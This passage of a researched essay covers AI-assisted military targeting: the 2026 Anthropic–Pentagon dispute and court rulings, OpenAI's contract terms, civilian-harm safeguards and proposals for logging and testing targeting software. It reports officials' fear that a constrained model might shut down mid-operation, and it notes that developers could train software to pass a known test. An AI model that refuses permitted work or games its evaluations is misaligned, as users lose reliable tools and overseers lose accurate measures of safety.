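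On February 24, 2026, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the concerns "understandable", and gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and the formal designation followed in March.

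The company's case was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) accepted that fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defense, but wrote that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power them. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not caught up with what AI can do with data the government can legally buy without a warrant. He agreed that the military, not a company, makes military decisions, and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

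The Pentagon's case was mainly about who decides how the military uses AI. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to WFMD, a Maryland radio station. By his account, the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed less about these uses than about whether a supplier could forbid them. Under Secretary Emil Michael said that Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception, and that one of its executives had questioned the use of Claude in an operation abroad. He feared that the company might make its software stop working. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank that supports the administration, Thayer (2026) also objects to uncertainty about a tool the military depends on.

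Voters can remove a president but not a chief executive, and a company might change its terms in the middle of a war. These are strong reasons not to give a supplier control over operations, but weaker reasons to blacklist a company that says openly what it will not sell, because the Pentagon could have bought another model.

Two courts applied different laws and reached different results. On August 27 a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism. She found no evidence that the company could access or switch off a model once the Pentagon had deployed it. She also noted that Amodei had told officials he had no objection to the operation in question. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

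On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law with a broader definition of risk. In the opinion, quoted at length in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but held that motive did not matter. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions forever. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the judges also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had meant the law to catch saboteurs, and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the Pentagon's terms or risk the same label.

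Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably grant it, given its record in three earlier cases.

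Anthropic's limit on weapons was fairly clear but otherwise a weak safeguard for noncombatants. The company could not detect a breach, other suppliers were ready to replace it, and the customer could punish it far more severely than it could punish the customer. The limit also did not cover most of the uses that have caused concern. Officers could use Claude to help rank targets in Iran without violating it, as long as a person made the final choice.

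OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" wording and sought protection in how its models are deployed. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the models run only in the cloud, where the company operates its own safety software and says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines. If that works as described, OpenAI can see more of how its models are used than Anthropic could. But its contract bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon can change its own policy, and the contract's limit would change with it.

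## Checks on individual attacks and accountability afterwards

No treaty covers targeting software, and suppliers' contracts limit it only weakly, so noncombatants depend mostly on checks that armed forces run on themselves before and after an attack. Each check catches only certain errors, which is how American forces could have a full set of them in 2015 and still destroy a hospital.

### Before an attack

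Rules of engagement are orders that tell troops when and against whom they may use force. They are often stricter than the law and are meant to stop troops from attacking the wrong kind of target or acting on too little evidence. American rules usually require "positive identification" of a target. But the DoD Inspector General (2026), the Pentagon's internal watchdog, found that the Joint Staff had not standardized how certain an identification must be. An officer who sees a computer's score of 83 out of 100 therefore has no official figure to compare it with.

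Legal advisers look for attacks that would break the law. In the American system the commander decides, so the advisers' influence depends on whether commanders want to hear from them. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has called military lawyers "roadblocks", according to ProPublica. With AI targeting, a lawyer who sees only one file at a time also needs to know how often the software is wrong about similar people or buildings.

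A no-strike list names places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals and schools, in case a planner does not know what is at an address. In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a Doctors Without Borders hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The hospital was on the list, but the crew had taken off in a hurry without a copy and mistook the hospital for a building the Taliban had seized. Before firing, the crew radioed the target's coordinates to headquarters, where officers had the list but did not notice the match. Software can compare two sets of coordinates instantly, so this is one of the easiest checks to automate, though it works only if the building is on the list.

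To estimate collateral damage, planners draw a circle around the aiming point to show how far the weapon's blast and fragments could reach, and look for civilian buildings inside it. If they find any, they try a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another angle of attack, then estimate how many civilians could still die. This process catches the wrong choice of weapon or time of day, but planners rely on the target file to be correct. If a school were listed as a barracks, they would count the civilians in nearby buildings but not the pupils in the school.

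Approval by a higher-ranking officer is meant to catch poor judgment by officers under pressure from the fighting around them. It does little to catch bad data, because senior officers mostly read the same file as their juniors. Albergotti notes that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the school in Minab was a military target. Reviewers would likewise have little reason to doubt a ranking produced by software.

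### After an attack

Casualty tracking can reveal patterns that are invisible in a single case. One patrol shooting a driver at a checkpoint may look like bad luck, but 40 such shootings in a year suggest that drivers cannot see or understand the signals to stop. For AI targeting, the records would also have to show which program and version proposed each target. An investigation looks for the cause of a particular death, and prosecution is for people who attacked civilians deliberately or recklessly.

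Payments can go to people harmed by lawful attacks, whom no court would compensate. Deciding whom to pay also forces an army to find out who died. The amounts have varied widely. The United States offered $6,000 to each family of those killed in the Kunduz hospital. It paid about €1.2 million to the family of Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian aid worker whom an American drone strike killed in 2015 while al-Qaeda was holding him hostage. *From Promise to Peril* (Thompson, Beckerle and Moffett, 2026) recalls that Iran litigated for eight years before the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million over the airliner shot down by the Vincennes. It also reports that Britain paid £32 million for more than 6,600 cases in Iraq and Afghanistan, an average of under £5,000.

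### Afghanistan after 2008

Human Rights Watch's *Americans deserve answers about civilian casualties in Iran* (2026) describes how frequent reports of civilian deaths in Afghanistan formed a grim pattern in the early and mid-2000s, while officials explained each one as an anomaly. In August 2008 an attack on the village of Azizabad killed about 90 civilians, by the UN's count. The American-led coalition tightened its rules that September and set up a cell in Kabul to track civilian casualties.

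General Stanley McChrystal, who took command in June 2009, went further. In a tactical directive that July, he allowed air attacks on homes only under limited conditions and told commanders to weigh the gain from using force against the harm of killing civilians. Troops were often supposed to withdraw from a compound where fighters were sheltering if they could do so safely. Commanders could use the tracking cell to see whether the new rules were working, and the UN mission in Afghanistan kept its own count of civilian casualties.

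| Civilian deaths | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by Afghan government and international forces | 828 | 596 | 440 |
| Of these, caused by air attacks | 552 | 359 | 171 |
| Caused by the Taliban and other insurgents | 1,160 | 1,630 | 2,080 |

Civilian deaths from air attacks fell by 69% in two years, even though US Air Force figures show that coalition aircraft dropped or fired roughly 5,000 weapons in both 2008 and 2010. The coalition also had far more troops in the country by 2010, which should have meant more fighting and more chances to kill civilians.

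But the larger force may also have helped, because a unit with enough soldiers nearby is less likely to need an emergency air strike. The decline had begun before McChrystal's directive, and a few disasters account for much of each year's toll. Still, the size of the fall while the fighting was getting worse is good evidence that the directives and the tracking saved lives. The rules depended on honest reporting, however. In September 2009 a German colonel, Georg Klein, called in American aircraft against two hijacked fuel tankers near Kunduz, falsely claiming that his troops were in contact with the enemy. The attack killed around 100 people, many of them villagers collecting fuel.

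Many soldiers thought the directive put them in danger. Five Americans died after an ambush at Ganjgal in September 2009, during which officers refused repeated requests for artillery. Military investigators blamed negligent leadership at the command post rather than the directive, which allowed troops to defend themselves. But cautious officers may well have read the rules as stricter than they were.

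### Near certainty

In May 2013 President Barack Obama adopted rules for strikes in places such as Yemen and Pakistan, outside areas of active hostilities. Officials had to be nearly certain that a strike would hit its target and hurt no civilians. They also had to conclude that capture was not feasible and that the target posed a continuing, imminent threat to Americans.

Civilian deaths in Pakistan were very low after the 2013 rules, but they had been falling before then. By 2012, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's count had dropped to at least 13 civilian deaths for the year, and the number of strikes had dropped to about 50. The rules partly formalized restraint that officials had already begun to practice. The CIA also reportedly had a waiver from the imminent-threat requirement in Pakistan, so the standard in force there was not exactly the published one.

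Officials could also wrongly conclude that they had near certainty. In December 2013 a drone strike in Yemen hit a wedding procession and killed 12 men, at least some of whom were probably civilians. The strike that killed Lo Porto and another hostage, the American Warren Weinstein, followed hundreds of hours of surveillance, and officials believed they had met the standard. For AI targeting, too, a demanding threshold helps only against errors that the available evidence could reveal, and overhead video of a compound, for example, cannot show people locked in a cellar.

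In *The Danger of a Perfect Strike*, Neugroschel (2019), then a US Navy lawyer, warns that such rules can also backfire, because limits stricter than the law reward fighters who hide among civilians. Her example is Sirte, a Libyan city held by the Islamic State in 2016, where American aircraft carried out 495 strikes in support of local forces. Planners had expected the operation to last weeks, but it took months, while residents lived under rulers who beat and executed them. Outside groups estimated that the fighting killed between 11 and 75 civilians.

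This is a good reason not to demand zero expected deaths everywhere. In Afghanistan, total civilian deaths also rose while those caused by the coalition fell, but insurgents there killed most of their victims with roadside bombs, suicide attacks and assassinations, and there is little reason to think the coalition's restraint led them to do so. The argument also doesn't apply to rules about verification, because an army that checks whether a building is a school gives its enemy no new reason to hide in one.

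### Why the gains did not last

McChrystal's reason for restraint was mainly military. He said that every innocent person killed creates at least ten new enemies, which he called "insurgent math". The exact number was a guess, but some evidence supports the idea. Luke Condra and colleagues (2010) found that in an average Afghan district, an incident in which the coalition killed or injured two civilians led to about six more insurgent attacks over the next six weeks. They found no comparable lasting effect in Iraq.

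A commander who holds this belief will protect civilians even if nobody makes him, which is probably why the directive worked so quickly. But the next commander or president may not hold it. In 2017 Defense Secretary James Mattis dropped a requirement that Taliban fighters be close to friendly forces before Americans could bomb them. American aircraft released 1,337 weapons in Afghanistan in 2016 and 7,423 in 2019. The UN counted 250 civilian deaths from all air attacks, including the Afghan air force's, in 2016 and 700 in 2019.

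The near-certainty standard changed just as easily, because presidents could revise it without a vote in Congress. In 2017 the Trump administration replaced Obama's rules with looser ones that let officials apply a lower standard to the risk of killing adult men than to the risk of killing women and children. President Biden restored near certainty in 2022, and Trump relaxed the rules again in 2025.

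The military argument for restraint is also weaker outside guerrilla wars. An army fighting guerrillas needs information from local people. An air force destroying missile launchers in Iran does not need the goodwill of people in Minab, at least in the short run. Most AI-assisted campaigns so far have been of this second kind, or have been fought by armies that had given up on winning over the population, so restraint in them needs a basis other than its usefulness to the commander.

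### The weakness of courts

Courts have rarely punished unlawful bombing afterwards. The charter of the Nuremberg tribunal listed the "wanton destruction of cities, towns or villages" as a war crime, but prosecutors there charged no one with area bombing. Telford Taylor, one of the American prosecutors, later explained that both sides had bombed cities, the Allies much more successfully. As with Dönitz and the submarines, a conviction would have condemned the victors too. A Yugoslav court did sentence the German general Alexander Löhr to death in 1947, partly for bombing Belgrade. In 1963 a Tokyo court found that the atomic bombings had violated international law, but awarded the survivors nothing.

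The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted several people of unlawful attacks. Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, received a life sentence for a campaign of sniping and shelling. The case against the Croatian general Ante Gotovina was closer to a dispute over targeting. In 2011 the trial judges sentenced him to 24 years in prison, partly because shells had landed more than 200 meters from any military target the judges could identify. The appeals judges unanimously found no basis for the 200-meter standard and acquitted him by three votes to two. None of these attacks came from aircraft, and the tribunal's prosecutor declined to open an investigation into NATO's bombing of Serbia.

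In 2024, the International Criminal Court issued warrants for four senior Russian officials and officers over missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. Russia does not recognize the court and will not hand them over. The United States isn't a member either. Its military disciplined 16 people over the strike on the Kunduz hospital but charged none of them with a crime, and it punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike that killed ten civilians in Kabul. German prosecutors dropped the case against Colonel Klein.

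Part of the reason is legal. Doubt about a person's status is supposed to protect that person from attack, but at trial reasonable doubt protects the accused. The judges in Galić's case held that prosecutors had to show that no reasonable person could have believed the victim was a fighter. An officer whose AI system gave the victim a high score could cite it as evidence that the belief was reasonable. Additional Protocol I also does not list failure to take precautions, in itself, among the grave breaches that states must prosecute. And responsibility for an AI-assisted strike may be divided among a developer who chose the training data, an analyst who skipped a check and a general who set the pace, none of whom intended to kill a civilian.

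Governments still have a duty to investigate, prosecute where appropriate and compensate victims, as Human Rights Watch argues. But criminal trials are best suited to individual wrongdoers, and most of the errors described here came from the way the work was organized. Administrative checks are more likely to catch such errors.

### The American civilian-harm program

The most ambitious attempt to build such checks began after the Kabul strike. New York Times reporting had also suggested, according to Lawfare, that deeper problems in Central Command led it to tolerate and underreport civilian casualties. In August 2022 the Pentagon published a plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions, due by September 2025. Around 200 people eventually worked on it, in the regional commands and at a new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence near the Pentagon.

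Before an operation, they were to map where civilians lived and worked and which services they depended on. Red teams, whose job is to challenge the rest of the staff's conclusions, would test whether a target had been misidentified. Afterwards, every command would report civilian harm in the same form to a shared database, so that planners could learn from other wars. A 2023 Pentagon instruction set "more likely than not" as the standard for accepting an allegation and gave commanders options for responding, including apologies, medical care and repairs. Thompson and her coauthors point out that earlier policy had limited condolence payments to "friendly" civilians.

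The DoD Inspector General judged in its main assessment that the Pentagon had mostly completed seven of the 11 objectives by February 2025, though an appendix lists only six. But the program's steering committee did not decide which offices were responsible for each action until December 2024, and testers found the database unusable. The Pentagon had also rejected a recommendation from Congress's auditors to set goals for measuring the program's effects, so there is no good evidence of how many lives it saved, if any.

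Then, in February 2025, the acting policy chief and the secretary of the Army each proposed eliminating or sharply reducing the center. Hegseth had still not announced a decision by April 2026, but the commands reassigned staff without waiting for one, and the Army stopped paying for the database and for red-team instructors. The Intercept's *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* reports that the center went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year. Central Command's team went from ten to one, although ProPublica found that the command refilled "a handful" of posts for the war with Iran.

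Federal law requires the Pentagon to operate the center and to have a policy on civilian casualties. In May 2025 the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the requirement for the center. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that Representative Adam Smith told the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." The inspector general concluded more cautiously that the department "may not comply". Just Security questions the political independence of the current inspector general, who previously had ties to the Trump administration. But the findings are so critical of the administration that any bias is more likely to have softened them than to have produced them.

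### The Pentagon's reasons

In the Pentagon's official response in December 2025, Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, wrote that the department had obeyed the law by naming a senior official for civilian casualties, and that the center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance, and thought the center and the policy should reflect "the current leadership's priorities and direction". The Joint Staff also said the department already complied with federal law, and attributed the end of red-team training to a shortage of funds.

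Hegseth's own reason is broader. In a speech quoted by Thompson and colleagues, he said he wants the military to pursue "maximum lethality, not tepid legality". Other critics of the program argue more carefully that the law of war and normal targeting procedures already protect civilians, and that another layer of oversight could have a "chilling effect" on commanders who need to act fast.

It was reasonable for anyone trying to cut bureaucracy to single out a plan with 133 actions and no measure of success. But the law also lists tasks, such as investigating allegations and sharing lessons, and appointing an official does not get them done. After Minab, it is hard to maintain that normal procedures are enough. Not everyone in the military thought the program got in its way, either. Officials from the Joint Staff and the commands told the inspector general that the cuts would increase the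 risk to American troops and missions, partly because a strike on a misidentified target wastes a weapon.

Former staff told ProPublica that if the program had been intact, they would have begun mapping civilian life in Iran months before the war and rechecked the no-strike list. That might well have saved the school. But by the end of 2024 the program had existed for more than two years, and no one had corrected the file.

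The cuts clearly reduced what the military knows about the results of its attacks. In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said he knew of one active investigation into civilian casualties from the 13,629 munitions used, while Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents. The Intercept's sources said that the center's remaining staff were not allowed to investigate major cases such as Minab.

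### An AI assistant

While losing most of its staff, the center developed a prototype AI assistant that helps military personnel analyze information about civilians in an area. In an Army exercise, it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97%. The center also used the spread of Maven to advance a second tool, which a defense official called a "better layer of protection" and which gives commands more complete information about the civilian environment.

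These are sensible uses of AI, and a small staff may need them more than a large one. The center's own report describes the software as an aid to human analysts, though some accounts describe it as a replacement. But the 97% saving in time does not measure accuracy. An assistant that summarizes an old database will miss a school that the database omits, however fast it works. People also have to act on what the assistant finds. Harper's figure of more than 100,000 Maven users, many of whom have nothing to do with targeting, still shows that the Pentagon has expanded its tools for planning operations much faster than its staff for protecting civilians.

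### The directive on human judgment

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) is the main American policy on human control of weapons. It requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force. It also requires rigorous testing in realistic conditions. But it does not define "appropriate", and a weapon can allow people to use their judgment without ensuring that they do.

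The larger gap is that the directive expressly excludes systems that are not weapon systems. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* lists the Pentagon's three categories as semi-autonomous weapons, operator-supervised autonomous weapons and autonomous weapons. A program that adds a name or a building to a target list doesn't fit any of these categories.

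CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from sensor to strike as a weapon system. That would bring Maven under the testing rules. It might also cover maps and email, so the definition would have to depend on whether a program's output can change who or what gets attacked. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the secretary of defense to update the directive within 90 days and then review it every year to keep pace with AI. These reviews could close the gap or loosen the rules, depending on who carries them out.

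Putting the standard into law would make it harder to abandon. A Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defense bill would do this and require that people keep "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But a statute is not enough if officials defund the office that carries it out, as the center's fate shows. Soldiers would also still need to know what judgment means in their own work. Official doctrine had not yet supplied any procedures for this, so one writer on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, drafted five for units.

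### Reviewing software that keeps changing

States have traditionally reviewed a new weapon once, before they start using it, because a weapon such as a rifle doesn't change after approval. Within months of a review, developers may have retrained targeting software on data from another country, and a commander may have lowered its threshold for identifying targets, even though the software still has the same name.

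One remedy is to keep a fixed set of test cases with known answers, including police officers, aid workers, schools beside barracks and people who have bought used phones. Each new version of the program would run through all of them. If it wrongly flagged more civilians than the approved version had, lawyers would review it again before anyone used it. The Pentagon's 2023 directive already requires new tests when weapon software changes. But test cases from one war may not resemble the next, and developers who know the test can train a program to pass it, so someone outside the development team would have to keep adding new cases.

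### Logs and expiry dates

A useful log would let an investigator reconstruct how a target got onto a list and who could have stopped it. For each target, it would record the source and date of every piece of data, the software version, the score and the threshold. It would also record which evidence the reviewer opened, for how long, and who dismissed any warning. With such a log, investigators could establish within hours whether a human made the final decision in the Minab strike, a question that was still open eight months later. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target, but the retired general David Petraeus said only that he believed a human had made the final decision.

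Commanders might use logs to blame the most junior person who clicked "approve", and an army can classify the logs and show them to no one. Logs are most useful if an inspector outside the chain of command holds a copy that nobody can edit.

An expiry date would deal more directly with the error at Minab. Each entry in a target database would record when an analyst last confirmed it against new evidence. After a set period, the software would not schedule the target until somebody had checked it again. The period could depend on the target, perhaps a year for a runway, a few months for a building, and minutes for a person's location.

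This would require few staff. Checking 10,000 buildings twice a year, at half an hour per check, would take 10,000 hours, or about six full-time analysts. The software has to lock the entry rather than just display a warning, because commanders reportedly bypassed the warnings before the attack on Iran. In an emergency, a senior officer could override the lock by logging a name and a reason. Analysts might confirm old entries without checking them, so the system should require a recent image with each confirmation.

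### What Central Command changed

Central Command has reportedly adopted some of these ideas. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which relays reporting by Bloomberg, says the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after the strike. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building is military or civilian. Planners use more public information, and must do more to update the information on a planned target before anyone authorizes an attack.

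These changes address the right problem, and they are some evidence that institutions can learn even when they won't publicly admit a mistake. But Maven still cannot correct the military's authoritative databases. If it flags a school and nobody updates the original entry, the error will remain for the next planner who uses a different tool. Some defense officials remain worried about outdated intelligence. The new procedures are also internal policy, like McChrystal's directive, so the command could drop them as quietly as it adopted them. *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) argues that the law of armed conflict requires learning and reform after Minab, which would give the changes a firmer basis than one commander's preference.

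### Building tools to prevent harm

Larry Lewis, a former government adviser, worked on the coalition's casualty data in Afghanistan. He found that troops often killed civilians because they had mistaken them for fighters, an error that a better estimate of collateral damage cannot prevent. He concludes that faster or more accurate targeting will not automatically protect civilians. Armies have to ask for tools that prevent harm to civilians, which he thinks they rarely do, and then assess whether those tools work.

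In a 2022 study for CNA, a research organization that works for the US military, Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski suggested that such tools could warn that people had walked into the area since planners made their estimate, or that analysts might have switched to following the wrong car. The tools could also recognize a red cross on a roof. They would alert planners to reasons not to attack, whereas current systems serve mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, as the former American diplomat Steven Feldstein told O'Connor.

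Targets per day and minutes per target are easy to count, but they don't measure how well targeting software protects civilians. To measure that, testers could plant 50 known schools and clinics, labeled as military sites, among 1,000 target files in an exercise and count how many a team catches with and without the software. If the team catches 30 without the software and 45 with it, the software is helping. If the team catches only 20 with the software, the reviewers are probably trusting it too much.

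An exercise cannot reproduce the pressure of a real campaign, so armies would also need evidence from war. The Pentagon has published none for Maven, and Shabibi found no sign of a benefit in its early use in Somalia. The evidence is hard to collect because a canceled attack leaves no damage to investigate. To know whether using the software had spared anyone, armies would have to start recording which strikes were canceled and why.
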